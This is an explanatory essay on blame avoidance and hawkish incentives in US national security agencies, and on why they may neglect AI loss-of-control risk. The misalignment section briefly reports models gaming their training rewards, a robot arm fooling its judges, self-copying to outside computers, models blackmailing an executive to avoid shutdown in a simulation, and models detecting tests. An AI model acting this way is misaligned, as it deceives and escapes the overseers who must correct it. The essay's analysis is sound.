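# Blame, careers and hawkishness in national security agencies, and what they mean for AI loss-of-control risk

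## The claim and the concepts it needs

National security agencies are the parts of a government that prepare for war, collect intelligence and manage relations with foreign powers. Much of their work is judging dangers before anyone can be sure of them. They can miss a threat, by failing to warn of a real danger, or raise a false alarm, by warning of a danger that isn't real. Critics have long argued that officials in these agencies work under asymmetric blame, meaning they suffer far more for one kind of error than for the opposite kind, regardless of how much harm each does. These critics say that an official who looks soft on a rival state risks their career, while one who exaggerates the threat from it risks very little, and that hardly anyone suffers for neglecting a hazard with no enemy behind it.

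The claim matters for AI because AI poses both kinds of danger. A rival may get ahead, and the technology may escape the control of its developers, whichever country they are in. Officials who are held responsible only for falling behind have good reason to press for speed and little reason to spend time or money on control.

Pressing for speed in this way is one form of hawkishness, a preference for confrontation, military strength or speed over restraint or cooperation when dealing with a rival state. Hawkishness may or may not be mistaken, but threat inflation is by definition a mistake or worse, because it means presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence supports. It doesn't have to involve lying, according to a chapter on the subject from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. A speaker can describe the worst case truthfully and leave out how unlikely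 it is.

### The officials and what they stand to lose

Most research on the question concerns the United States. The largest agency there is the defense department, or Pentagon, called the Department of War in its 2026 documents. It contains the armed services, each with its own intelligence staff. The Central Intelligence Agency is separate from the military and exists to supply assessments, so it has more reason than the armed services to get them right. Diplomats work for the State Department. The Commerce Department, which few people think of as a security agency, enforces export limits on advanced chips.

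Career staff stay on from one president to the next. They work under political appointees, whom the president chooses and can remove. Congress approves funding and holds hearings, and the Senate approves or rejects nominees for senior posts.

Careers in national security depend on other people's decisions. Superiors grant or refuse promotion. Most of the jobs require a clearance, which is permission to read secret material. Security officers grant it, and close foreign ties can put it in doubt. Senators can refuse to confirm a nominee over something the nominee wrote years earlier. Appointees can be dismissed more quickly than civil servants. An inquiry by Congress or a special commission can publicly link an official to a failure, which may also ruin the official's chance of a later job at a defense contractor, a think tank or an AI company.

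Much of the pressure acts before anyone is blamed. For *Under Pressure* (2024), Cerny and Truex interviewed 55 American foreign policy professionals. Several said that people who hoped to serve in government chose their words about China more carefully than people who had given up that hope. In an accompanying survey, one respondent reported being advised not to come across as a "panda-hugger". This is blame avoidance, which means choosing policies, wording or procedures to limit one's own exposure to blame rather than to get the best result.

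Agencies also have turf to lose, meaning the tasks, authority and budget that they regard as their own and defend against other agencies. The Cato Institute chapter argues that agencies promote threats that suit their existing methods and stay quiet about threats that would demand new ones. New methods would bring a new hierarchy, which the people at the top of the old one don't want.

### The claim in four steps

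1. When a rival gains, investigators can trace the gain to named officials.
2. Officials who seem soft on the rival pay for it.
3. Officials who neglect a diffuse hazard (a danger with no enemy behind it, no clear date and no single agency responsible for preventing it) seldom pay.
4. Attention and money therefore go to the rival.

A dispute in Washington in December 2026 shows how blame is traced to officials. Senators want to know why the Commerce Department took so long to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore firm suspected of diverting Nvidia's advanced AI chips to China. *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman 2026) quotes Tom Cotton, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, as saying "We need to find out who it was". Other lawmakers have talked of removing Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, or of taking away his authority over exports. *Nvidia Scandal Puts Trump Allies at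 Odds Ahead of Lutnick Testimony* (Cameron 2026) reports that a former official of the Commerce bureau that polices exports said blame for diverted chips would "absolutely" fall on Lutnick and his undersecretary, Jeff Kessler. So far Lutnick has not been punished, and the White House says the president has complete confidence in him. The administration had also loosened chip restrictions despite intelligence warnings, which officials terrified of looking soft would be unlikely to do.

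The case for a penalty on softness rests partly on simple reasoning. In *It's Smart Politics to Exaggerate Terrorist Threats*, the security technologist Schneier argues that nothing happens to a politician who plays down a danger and is right, but being wrong even once ends their career. The American Conservative's *Why Threat Inflation Flourishes* extends the point to foreign threats in general. It argues that colleagues and journalists condemn officials far more readily for missing a threat than for exaggerating one, and that they call the official with the accurate, calmer view naive.

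A powerful person can reverse the penalty, however. In November 2026 President Trump intervened to restore Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive, although Huang had once called being a China hawk "unpatriotic". The Washington Post, excerpted in Political Wire's *Trump Delivers Setback to China Hawks* (2026), called this a blow to the administration's China skeptics but noted that Trump left the tighter chip controls in place. Blame can also restrain soldiers. Scholars commonly hold that officers are more cautious than civilians about starting a war, and *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone Than Statesmen?* suggests they may be cautious because civilian leaders can punish them for botched ventures.

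Schneier and *The American Conservative* both compare overstating the threat from an enemy with missing it. If only that comparison mattered, officials would over-warn about every danger, including runaway AI. The claim also requires that missing an enemy harms an official more than missing a hazard with no enemy behind it, and an argument about terrorists or foreign states cannot show this.

The Cato Institute chapter comes closer. It explains a government's response to a danger by who benefits from the response and who bears the burden. When a few benefit and the burden is spread over everyone, as with a weapons program, the few organize and the response is large. When the burden falls on a few and the benefits are spread thinly, the response may be feeble. A danger in which no group has a concentrated interest meets indifference. Limits on AI development would fit the second pattern, since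 a handful of companies and military programs would bear the burden and everyone else would share the benefit. But this is a theory of lobbying, so it explains why nobody pushes for action on a diffuse hazard, and only by extension why nobody is penalized for failing to act.

The Carnegie Endowment (2002) compared two budget lines from around the time of the September 11 attacks: $8 billion a year for national missile defense and $1.7 billion for combating terrorism that involves weapons of mass destruction. The contrast is suggestive, but terrorists are enemies too, and budget lines don't show why the money was allocated. Staffing may matter as much as blame, because a hazard that no office covers has no analyst to stress it. Just Security, a national security law and policy site, observes that a senior analyst who covers one terrorist group will probably stress its capabilities and fail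 to compare them with other threats.

### Misalignment and loss of control

Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting up to trillions of numbers until its behavior scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line, and the aim it picks up may differ from the one they intended. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper for security officials from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives two small examples. In the first, researchers trained a program to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and still went to the right-hand end. In the second, human judges watched a robot arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object. The arm learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so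 that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

Loss of control is more serious than an arm fooling a camera, which harms nobody. It is a situation in which AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily correct or stop them. CNAS describes one route to it, in which a system copies itself to outside computers and runs there, beyond its operators' reach.

AI loss of control is about the hardest case one could pick for the theory of asymmetric blame, because there is no enemy. CNAS distinguishes sabotage by an adversary from misalignment, which can arise in ordinary training, stay hidden through testing and get worse as the system becomes more capable.

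The probability is also in dispute. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic found that leading models in a simulated office would often blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Critics called the scenarios unrealistic, and the researchers partly agreed. In March 2026 CNAS judged that misalignment had so far been more severe in experiments than in actual use. It also warned that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so good results may be misleading.

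Finally, the danger comes from technology built by the official's own side. An official who raises it is criticizing a colleague's program, and perhaps proposing a delay that the rival could exploit. Caution about AI may then look like softness on China, and officials would be penalized for it even though the subject has nothing to do with China.

### Four explanations of the same behavior

Suppose an agency spends heavily on outpacing a rival in AI and very little on keeping AI under control. Incentives may explain this, if officials are protecting their careers. Officials may also sincerely believe the rival is the main danger, because of their training and the information they see. The cause may be self-selection, with hawkish people choosing these jobs and others staying away. Or the agency's judgment may be correct. Any of these four explanations could account for the statement in the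 Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by CNAS, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Micah Zenko, an analyst quoted in The American Conservative, admitted having no good answer to why officials exaggerate, since nobody can read minds. But the explanations lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | Private views and official conduct | What should change the conduct | Past estimates of the rival |
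|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Private views are milder | Anonymity, retirement, or a leader who punishes different errors | Lean toward alarm, most of all where blame is likeliest |
| Sincere belief | The two match | New facts or different training, but not anonymity | May err in either direction |
| Self-selection | The two match, and the views are older than the job | Different recruits | Lean the way the recruits leaned |
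| Correct judgment | The two match | A change in the rival's real strength or aims | Right on average |

The last column depends on whether an agency thought the attacks it warned about were more likely than they were. A count of false alarms can't settle this, because a sensible agency will issue many warnings that come to nothing if a missed attack does far more harm than a wasted warning.

Cerny and Truex tested the effect of anonymity. In 2023 they surveyed 495 professionals, mostly think-tank staff, and asked a random half to type in their names before answering. This made no clear difference in the full sample, which counts against the idea that everyone in Washington is pretending. But among the 108 who said that they or their colleagues had felt social pressure over their views on China, the named people gave more hawkish answers to several questions, by roughly a quarter to half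 a point on a five-point scale. Of the about 75 people who described the pressure, 60 said it pushed them to be more hawkish or critical of China. The subgroup analysis was exploratory, and only 15 of the 495 worked for the government at the time. Cerny and Truex had also expected junior people to shift most, but it was senior people who expressed colder views of China when named.

*The Elusive Consensus* (Lin and Ralston 2026) offers more support for belief and self-selection. In December 2022, Lin and Ralston asked people how threatening they found China's Belt and Road Initiative, under which China builds ports, railways and pipelines abroad. On a scale from 0 to 6, policymakers rated the threat 0.82 to 1.07 points higher than think-tank researchers, academics or the public did. These policymakers had served under George W. Bush, Obama or Trump in his first term, so many had presumably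 left office and had less to fear from a superior. Security experts saw more threat than other experts, and East Asia specialists saw less. Lin and Ralston attribute this to professional training, but people choose their specialty, and a single survey cannot separate the effects of training from those of self-selection.

The explanations also reinforce one another. Cerny and Truex met people who were thinking of leaving the field because of the pressure, and if the less hawkish leave, incentives will have changed who remains in it. The Cato Institute chapter describes new leaders who grow up amid exaggerated warnings and repeat them, some because it is safe and others because they have come to believe them.

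There is a serious case that the hawks are right about China. *Red Lines* (2026), a risk assessment of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and calls them a serious and growing threat to American security. The more hawkish of Cerny and Truex's interviewees thought Washington still underestimated China. But an accurate view of China is not enough to show that neglecting loss of control is wise. That also depends on how large the danger from loss of control is and what would have to be given up to reduce it.

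Some hawks take both dangers seriously. The magazine UnHerd divides hawks into an "Accelerate America" camp and an "Obstruct China" camp, and reports that the more officials fear AI itself, the more they favor obstruction. *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026), from FDD, a think tank with a hard line on China, calls for stronger federal oversight partly because AI companies warn that their models could escape human control.

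### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal reasoning about blame can show that sensible people would punish errors unevenly, but not that they did. Case histories can show how an error ruined a career, but historians favor dramatic cases, and little is recorded about officials who overrated a rival and kept their jobs. Some officials prospered by cooperating with a rival, which limits how general the claim can be.

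Records of past estimates can show whether they leaned in one direction over many years, and records of job moves can show who hires whom, but neither can show people's motives. China is a useful comparison because if its officials behave the same way under a different promotion system, American elections and Senate hearings cannot be the whole cause of that behavior.

Experiments come closest to isolating a cause, but they usually study ordinary citizens instead of officials, with nothing real at stake. Surveys can reach private opinion. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) is one example, and its foreword describes a gap between what practitioners judge and what their institutions do. Incentives would produce such a gap, but so would slow budgets or disputes over jurisdiction. Official documents record what an agency orders and which office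 is responsible for a hazard, but seldom what happened to people who did not comply.

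## Theories of why blame falls unevenly

The theory of blame avoidance began as an account of elected politicians. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones. Weaver traced this to voters' negativity bias, their tendency to give losses and failures more weight than gains and successes of the same size. A politician who helps one group and hurts another equally may therefore lose votes on balance.

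Politicians can try to avoid blame by keeping an awkward choice off the agenda, passing the decision to someone else, finding a scapegoat, or abandoning an unpopular position for the winning side. They may even give up the freedom to decide case by case, although using it well could have earned them credit. Weaver also described politicians who keep putting money into failing policies because stopping would mean admitting failure. Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon analyst whose 1971 essay Weaver cites, had similarly argued that presidents kept doing just enough in Vietnam to avoid losing the war before the next election.

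Career officials don't face voters, but the politicians they work for do. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* reports a finding that performance data make elected officials more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible only when the data are bad. Career officials who are blamed can lose a promotion, their reputation or a policy they care about. *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance* (Hinterleitner and Sager, 2016) adds that officials respond to the threat they perceive, which may differ from the real one. A few well-known ruined careers could therefore frighten many officials whose own jobs are safe.

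### Hood's three strategies

Christopher Hood, a British scholar of government, sorted the tactics by what an official tries to change. *Fighting Fires in Testing Times* (Hood, Jennings and colleagues, 2007) sets out the scheme and then tests part of it.

Presentational strategies use spin, excuses or careful wording to influence public perception. In Just Security's *Hyping the Terrorist Threat*, a former CIA terrorism analyst writes that even when a terrorist group had suffered serious setbacks, the agency preferred reports that said the group might lash out to prove it was still active. If an attack followed, nobody could say that the report had missed it. The analyst thinks managers were mainly protecting budgets, though, so the example shows only that such wording would also protect against blame.

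Officials use agency strategies to limit their formal responsibility, usually by delegating or sharing a decision. ("Agency" here refers to who acts, not to government agencies.) After the September 11 attacks, the CIA obtained written opinions from the Justice Department that its harsh interrogation methods were lawful, which meant that lawyers in another department shared responsibility for the program.

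Policy strategies use policies or procedures to protect officials from blame, often by removing discretion. According to Just Security, the Bush administration used color-coded terrorism warnings to make the public more resilient, but also to shield itself from blame in advance. An official who raises the alert level has a defense if an attack comes and little to explain if it doesn't.

Hood and colleagues point out that agency and policy strategies have to be in place before something goes wrong. Afterwards, an official is left mostly with presentational ones. For a diffuse hazard, the easiest protection against blame is never to have accepted responsibility for it. An agency that competes for tasks that bring money and prestige may be content to leave a thankless one unassigned.

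It is less clear whether these strategies work. Hood and colleagues tracked about 100 days of newspaper blame after two British school exam failures, in Scotland in 2000 and England in 2002. They expected officials to deny the problem, then admit it but deny responsibility, and only then admit both. Officials roughly followed that course, and ministers took two to three weeks to reach full admission. But the results cast doubt on how well spin works, and on the idea that ministers escape blame by delegating a service to a separate body.

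The penalties also matched the harm poorly. In Scotland, missing or incomplete data affected 16,748 candidates, and the people who left or lost their posts in the first weeks were managers at the examinations authority. The problem in England was much smaller, with regrading raising the final results of 1,945 candidates, but the education secretary resigned. The minister had other troubles at the time, and two cases prove little, but officials who watched both would not have concluded that greater harm brings heavier penalties.

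Hood later expanded the scheme into a book. *The Blame Game* (2011), a Times Higher Education review of the book, quotes Hood's admission that nobody has systematically tested whether the strategies work. Miller and Reeves (2022) found in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* that elected executives who accept blame in a crisis keep more public support than those who deflect it. The theory could still hold, because it requires only that officials believe deflection will protect them.

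It is harder to show that fear of blame was the motive at all. Boerbaitz, in *The Blame Game*, another review of the book, notes that an official who hands decisions to an advisory board may want cover, better decisions or both. Outsiders usually can't tell which. Fear of blame can also do good, for example by discouraging officials from bending health and safety rules, as Massey observes in a review of the book for a London School of Economics blog. So if officials neglect AI loss of control, the problem may be that they face too little blame for neglecting it, not that they fear blame in general.

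### An official's expected penalty

Hinterleitner and Sager argue that officials have limited means of protecting themselves and use those means mainly where the risk of blame is greatest. As a simple model, an official's expected penalty for neglecting a danger is the chance that harm occurs, times the chance that others trace it to the official while he or she is still in post, times the size of the penalty.

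The formula does not include the amount of harm. Harm affects the official only if it changes how hard people look for someone to blame or how severely they punish. The table compares two dangers over four years, using only invented numbers.

| | Rival gains a military edge | Diffuse hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 5% | 10% |
| Harm if it occurs (arbitrary units) | 100 | 500 |
| Expected harm | 5 | 50 |
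| Chance of tracing it to the official in post | 60% | 4% |
| Penalty (10 = end of a career) | 10 | 10 |
| Official's expected penalty | 0.30 | 0.04 |

The diffuse hazard is twice as likely and five times as harmful as the rival, so its expected harm is ten times as great. Yet the official's expected penalty for neglecting it is less than a seventh of the expected penalty for neglecting the rival. The 4 percent could come from a one-in-five chance that the official is still in the job when the harm arrives, and a one-in-five chance that investigators then connect it to the official's neglect.

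If the chance of tracing the diffuse hazard rises from 4 to 30 percent and everything else stays the same, the two penalties are equal. At 60 percent, the same chance as for the rival, the diffuse hazard carries twice the rival's penalty, and a self-protective official should worry about it more. A law that named one official as responsible, or a rule that officials must record the warnings they receive, might produce such a change.

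An official will also consider how much their work can reduce each risk. Suppose a month's work would cut either chance of harm by a tenth. Work on the rival then lowers the official's expected penalty by 0.03, and work on the diffuse hazard lowers it by 0.004. Self-interest alone would favor work on the diffuse hazard only if that work were more than seven and a half times as effective.

The incentive gets worse when controlling the hazard means slowing down. Suppose a delay would remove the diffuse hazard entirely but raise the chance of a rival gaining an edge from 5 to 6 percent. The delay would be good for the country, because it removes 50 units of expected harm and adds one, but bad for the official, because it removes 0.04 of expected penalty and adds 0.06. With different numbers, the delay could be bad for the country too, and many hawks believe that it would be.

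Bigger disasters usually bring bigger inquiries, so traceability should rise with harm up to a point. But if an AI catastrophe killed everyone, or destroyed the institutions that hold officials to account, nobody could trace it to anyone. The expected penalty would be zero whether the chance of catastrophe was 1 percent or 50 percent, so fear of blame gives officials no reason to prevent it.

Officials have reasons besides blame to prevent an AI catastrophe that would leave nobody to blame them, since they and their families would die too. Nuclear war might also have left nobody to assign blame, but the American government still began fitting locks to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s to prevent unauthorized use. Fear of blame may have contributed to that decision, because people would have survived to investigate a stolen or accidentally detonated bomb. The comparable case in AI is a serious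 but survivable incident, for which someone could still lose their job.

### Why sensible voters may discourage prevention

*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) explains underspending on prevention without the psychological bias that Weaver attributes to voters. In its mathematical model of elections, prevention costs money now and brings benefits over time, and politicians know their own motives but voters don't. The voters are fully rational and certain that incumbents spend less on preventing disasters than is good for voters, but they still reelect those incumbents at very high rates.

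An invented example shows how suspicion about motives could have this effect. A flood barrier costs $1 billion. It is worth $1.5 billion to voters if an honest politician builds it, but only $0.5 billion if a crooked one builds it to enrich friendly contractors. Voters can't tell which kind they have until a flood comes. If six in ten proposals are crooked, the average barrier is worth $0.9 billion, less than it costs. Voters then do best to oppose anyone who proposes one, even though they know they are losing some good barriers, and honest politicians learn not to propose them.

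Requests for AI oversight can meet the same suspicion, because an established company may want rules that its smaller competitors can't afford. The argument comes from a model of elections, so applying it to security agencies means replacing voters with superiors and members of Congress, which seems reasonable but goes beyond the model. The argument also suggests a different remedy than negativity bias would. If the problem is that nobody can tell useful prevention from waste, independent tests of the spending would help, but telling people to be calmer about losses would not.

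### Bureaucratic politics and the selling of threats

Officials also have agencies to defend. *Essence of Decision* (1971), by the political scientist Graham Allison, uses the Cuban missile crisis to argue that what governments do may come from the routines of large organizations or from bargaining among officials with different jobs, and that governments often don't act like a single person choosing the best option. The usual slogan is "where you stand depends on where you sit", known as Miles's law after Rufus Miles, an American administrator.

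Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, developed the idea in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974). One of his main cases was missile defense in 1967. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, thought a large system against Soviet missiles would be futile and speed up the arms race. The military chiefs and powerful members of Congress wanted one, and President Johnson faced an election in which opponents could accuse him of leaving the country undefended. McNamara announced a small system, justified mainly as a defense against China. The small system gave Johnson an answer to the accusation without committing him to the full one.

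If Miles's law holds, different agencies should fear different errors. A trade official might worry about lost sales, and a diplomat about a failed negotiation. Rivalry between agencies may also correct exaggeration. The Cato Institute chapter, by Benjamin Friedman, describes an optimistic theory in which the air force challenges the army's inflated account of an enemy because the army's extra money might come out of the air force's budget. But this correction requires an agency with something to lose, and there may be nobody to speak up about a hazard if no agency's budget depends on it. Miles's law is also only a tendency, because an adviser's agency often predicts the adviser's position, especially on budgets and roles, but not reliably.

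Writers on threat inflation put more weight on salesmanship. The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann argued in 2004 that public debate had failed to expose the Bush administration's weak claims about Iraq before the 2003 invasion partly because of the president's control over intelligence, the authority presidents have in foreign policy, and the shock of September 11. Kaufmann suggested that one sign of inflation is a series of worst-case claims about largely unrelated facts. An honest analyst would probably understate the threat in some of them.

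Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer, who edited a 2009 collection on the subject, compared official alarm with what a disinterested analysis would justify. That standard is sensible for estimates of how many missiles an enemy has, but it is hard to use for AI loss of control, because people with no obvious stake disagree enormously about the danger.

Friedman thinks scholars are too quick to explain errors about threats as honest misperception. In the Cato Institute chapter, he argues that leaders often choose a policy first and then look for a danger to justify it. Power in Washington is divided among so many committees and agencies that a leader may need a sense of emergency to get anything done. Friedman concedes that such alarms rarely work, but he expects leaders to respond to the failures with more alarming claims.

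An exaggerated briefing might serve an analyst's career, an office's budget or a president's policy. The distinction matters because the career motive weakens when the person no longer wants another job. Friedman describes think-tank analysts who hope to join a future administration and learn that they can safely warn of almost any danger except overreaction. He also allows that self-selection may play a part, since people who choose to study weapons tend to believe in using them, much as environmental analysts are usually environmentalists.

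Budgets can give an office a motive to exaggerate threats that persists even as its staff change. At the CIA, according to Just Security, offices that covered dangerous groups received attention and resources, while offices that covered declining groups could lose staff and money. Managers therefore kept reports from describing a threat as "diminished" and preferred words such as "diversified". This motive doesn't require anyone to fear being blamed for an attack. If budgets are the cause, exaggeration should increase as a threat fades, because that is when the office is most at risk of cuts.

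A leader trying to win support for a policy is likely to exaggerate the threat that justifies it, and may play down the same threat once the policy changes. Neither this motive nor the budget motive is strictly a case of asymmetric blame. Protecting individual analysts from punishment would do little to weaken either, so a reformer who mistakes the motive could easily choose the wrong remedy.

### When blame favors caution

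Drug regulation seems to reverse the pattern. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have long argued that its reviewers suffer more for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one. Around 1960 thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe and elsewhere, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had held up its approval in the United States, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. When a good drug arrives late, patients die of their disease, and their families may never learn that a treatment was waiting. Reviewers therefore have a clear incentive to be cautious, though the critics may be wrong that the FDA is too cautious overall.

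In the penalty model, approval of a harmful drug is easy to trace because there is a signed file and there are victims whom reporters can find. The harm from delay is spread among people nobody can identify. In security the same reasoning usually favors alarm, because a missed attack has a date and known victims, while the cost of a false alarm goes unnoticed in a budget. In both fields officials avoid the error that others can more easily see and blame them for, whether it is an action, such as approving a drug, or a failure to act, such as not giving a warning.

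The balance of blame can also shift within one agency. In the 1980s people with AIDS knew which experimental drugs they were waiting for, and in 1988 they protested outside the FDA's headquarters. They made the delay visible and linked it to the FDA. The agency then gave patients with life-threatening diseases faster access to new drugs.

Several conditions therefore seem to decide which way blame pushes officials. The harm must be a recognizable event and must occur while the responsible people are still around. Hinterleitner (2020), in *Mapping the Influence of Issue Characteristics*, finds that the content of disputes over blame depends on how salient an issue is and how close it is to ordinary people's lives. Preventing the harm must be part of someone's job, or investigators cannot point to a duty that anyone failed to meet. Someone must also want to blame the officials. Hood, as quoted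 by Massey, expects blame avoidance where officials have careers to protect and their accusers stand to gain.

Much of the theory comes from Britain and the United States. *Confront or concede?* argues that countries with power-sharing traditions expect and accept different behavior from officials under attack. The pressures that push American officials toward alarm may not have the same effect elsewhere.

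Under these conditions, blame need not always favor speed in AI. If a law required a named official to approve each powerful AI system before its release, and an approved system escaped control, investigators would look first at the official who had approved it. That official would be in much the same position as an FDA reviewer, and might well block safe and useful systems.

Something similar may already happen on a small scale when agencies buy AI for their own use. If a tool leaks secrets, the officer who approved it can be identified, but nobody can identify the officer who failed to buy a good one. Under this theory, the same agency could be too timid about adopting AI and too eager for the country to win an AI race. Critics who say security agencies are too cautious about AI may be right about purchasing, even if others are right that the agencies neglect loss of control.

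### Recasting the hazard as an enemy

The theory also predicts how agencies will describe loss of control when they can't ignore it, based on Friedman's point that agencies promote the threats that suit their existing methods. Even a threat with an enemy behind it may be unwelcome if it disrupts the agency's work. For example, the Cato Institute chapter suggests that the Coast Guard might hesitate to promote the terrorist threat if counterterrorism took it away from patrolling harbors.

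Misalignment fits poorly with the work of security agencies because it can arise in a system that nobody has attacked. Cyberattacks fit well, since agencies already have staff, budgets and procedures for them, and Congress knows whom to question after a breach. Officials who want action on AI control, and those who only want to appear to be acting, therefore have a reason to describe the problem as hackers tampering with a model, a foreign power stealing one, or a rival releasing something unsafe. If this is right, agencies will present a diffuse hazard as an enemy or a cyber threat.

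American preparation for epidemics offers a partial precedent. After someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, funding for defense against biological weapons rose sharply, and some of it strengthened laboratories and hospitals that also deal with natural disease. But the anthrax killed five people, so the government had good reason to treat biology as a security problem.

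Recasting may sometimes help with AI too. Computer security that stops a thief from copying a model out of a company's systems may also make it harder for the model to copy itself out. It offers much less protection against a model that has learned the wrong aim and pursues it with the access its operators gave it. Secrecy meant to keep out foreign spies could make this problem worse by also keeping out independent researchers who might notice the fault.

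An agency that discusses misalignment plainly in its technical papers but emphasizes hackers and rivals when it asks for money would be good evidence for the prediction. Enemy language in an official document would be weaker evidence and would not confirm the prediction by itself, because AI systems do face attacks and an official trained in computer security may sincerely see every failure as a possible intrusion. An agency that gave misalignment its own staff and deadlines, without mentioning an adversary, would be evidence against the prediction.

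## The "Who lost China" purge and its effect on later officials

People who argue that American officials fear looking soft on a rival often trace the fear to the treatment of the State Department's China specialists after the Communist victory in China. In 1949 Mao Zedong's Communists won the Chinese civil war against Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists, whom the United States had supported. In February 1950 Senator Joseph McCarthy accused the State Department of harboring Communists, and he and others blamed its China specialists for "losing" the country. By the end of 1954 four of the best-known specialists had left the diplomatic service.

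President Truman had created a system in 1947 in which each department ran a loyalty board and a separate Loyalty Review Board checked the results. At first a board could find against employees only if it had reasonable grounds to believe they were disloyal. In April 1951 Truman lowered the standard to reasonable doubt about their loyalty, and the State Department had to reconsider cases it had already decided.

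### Four careers

John Service warned in a wartime memo that China was heading for civil war and that the Communists might be extremely hard to defeat. In an oral history published by ADST, an archive of diplomats' recollections, Service says a senior adviser wrote "ridiculous" and "preposterous" in the memo's margins. In 1945 Service gave copies of some of his reports to the editor of *Amerasia*, a magazine on Asian affairs. The FBI arrested him, but a grand jury refused to indict him.

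According to the Supreme Court's opinion in the case, reproduced by FindLaw, the State Department cleared Service in 1945, 1946, 1947 and 1949, and its loyalty board cleared him again in October 1950 and July 1951. The Loyalty Review Board then held its own hearing and in December 1951 found reasonable doubt about his loyalty because of the documents he had given to *Amerasia*. Secretary of State Dean Acheson dismissed him at once. In *1950s—The McCarthy Witch Hunt*, published by AFSA, the diplomats' professional association, Service says that as far as he could find out, the White House had told the department there was "too much heat" to keep him. The Supreme Court overturned the dismissal in 1957 because Acheson had broken the department's own rules. It did not rule on whether Service deserved to be fired.

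John Paton Davies visited Mao's headquarters in October 1944 and predicted that China's future belonged to the Communists. He still advised against abandoning Chiang then, and later admitted underestimating the Communists' commitment to their ideology. According to ChinaFile's *The ‘Breaking of an Honorable Career’*, Davies went through nine loyalty examinations between 1949 and 1954. The first eight found no evidence of disloyalty. The ninth board instead considered his "judgment, discretion and reliability" and found against him. John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's Secretary of State, dismissed him on November 5, 1954. Davies went into the furniture business in Peru, and got his security clearance back in 1969.

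John Carter Vincent, the most senior of the China specialists, had criticized Chiang's government as corrupt and ineffective. Loftus recounts in *The Exile of a China Hand* that by 1951 the Senate was unlikely to confirm Vincent as an ambassador, so the State Department sent him to Tangier, a post that needed no Senate vote. The department's board cleared him three times, by TIME's count, but in December 1952 a panel of the Loyalty Review Board recommended his dismissal by a majority of one.

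The panel objected to Vincent's "studied praise of Chinese Communists" and his criticism of Chiang at a time when American policy was to support Chiang. In his reply, which appears with Truman's *Memorandum on the Secretary of State's Recommendation* (1953), Acheson argued that Vincent's duty was to report the facts as he saw them, including how a policy was failing. In January 1953, Acheson asked a group led by Learned Hand, a retired judge, to review the case, but he left office that month. Dulles found no solid case against Vincent but still made him retire at the end of March 1953.

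O. Edmund Clubb reported as early as 1932 that the Communists were popular in the areas they held. In 1950, after closing the American consulate in Beijing, he became head of the department's China office. The department suspended him and Davies the next year. The inquiry into Clubb centered on his 1932 visit to the New York office of a Communist magazine. He offered his private diaries in his defense, but their remarks about colleagues were so frank that the board thought him too indiscreet to be trusted with secrets. It called him a security risk but did not question his loyalty. TIME reported in 1952 that Acheson had overruled the board on an aide's recommendation, without studying the record himself. The department then moved Clubb to historical research and gave him no work, and he resigned five days after his suspension ended.

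Nobody has an exact count of the China specialists who left. ChinaFile cites a 1975 book by the journalist E. J. Kahn that names thirteen diplomats whose careers suffered to some degree. According to a State Department record, 51 of its loyalty board's cases ended over five years because the employee left before a decision, and in at least 20 of them the board had already voted to bring charges. But those figures cover the whole department, and some of the employees may have left for unrelated reasons.

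Of the four, Vincent is the clearest case of an official who lost his job for accurate reporting. The finding against Service concerned leaked documents, and the one against Clubb concerned discretion. Still, the department had known about *Amerasia* for six years and had kept clearing Service until the politics changed. Acheson also noted in his memo that General Albert Wedemeyer had testified to writing reports as critical of the Nationalists as Vincent's. No loyalty board pursued Wedemeyer or Patrick Hurley, the wartime ambassador whose optimism about Chiang proved badly wrong.

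Some of the caution began before McCarthy. In McKinzie's *O. Edmund Clubb Oral History Interview* (1976), Clubb says Hurley had several diplomats removed from China in 1945 after they sent Washington a report that contradicted him. Service remembered that a colleague who read his wartime proposal to send observers to Mao's headquarters thought it was a terrific assignment, but wasn't sure he wanted it because the Nationalists would resent whoever went.

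### From China to Vietnam

James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who worked at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, blamed the purge for part of the disaster in Vietnam. *How many times can we lose China?* (2007), a post on the history blog Frog in Well, credits him with making this argument first. The journalist David Halberstam made it famous in *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), and Theodore White, who had reported from wartime China, also made it in a 1978 memoir.

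They argue that the purge removed people who understood Asia, led the remaining officials to avoid candor, and left presidents afraid that opponents would blame them for "losing" Vietnam. Any one of these claims could be true without the others.

*How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) described the East Asia bureau of 1961 as the most rigid of the State Department's regional offices. Kennedy's appointees made no significant changes to its staff until that December, and hardly tried to bring back the exiled specialists. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2021), White holds that the department had lost the people who would have known about the long enmity between China and Vietnam. That knowledge would have been useful because many senior officials saw the war as a Chinese or Soviet project.

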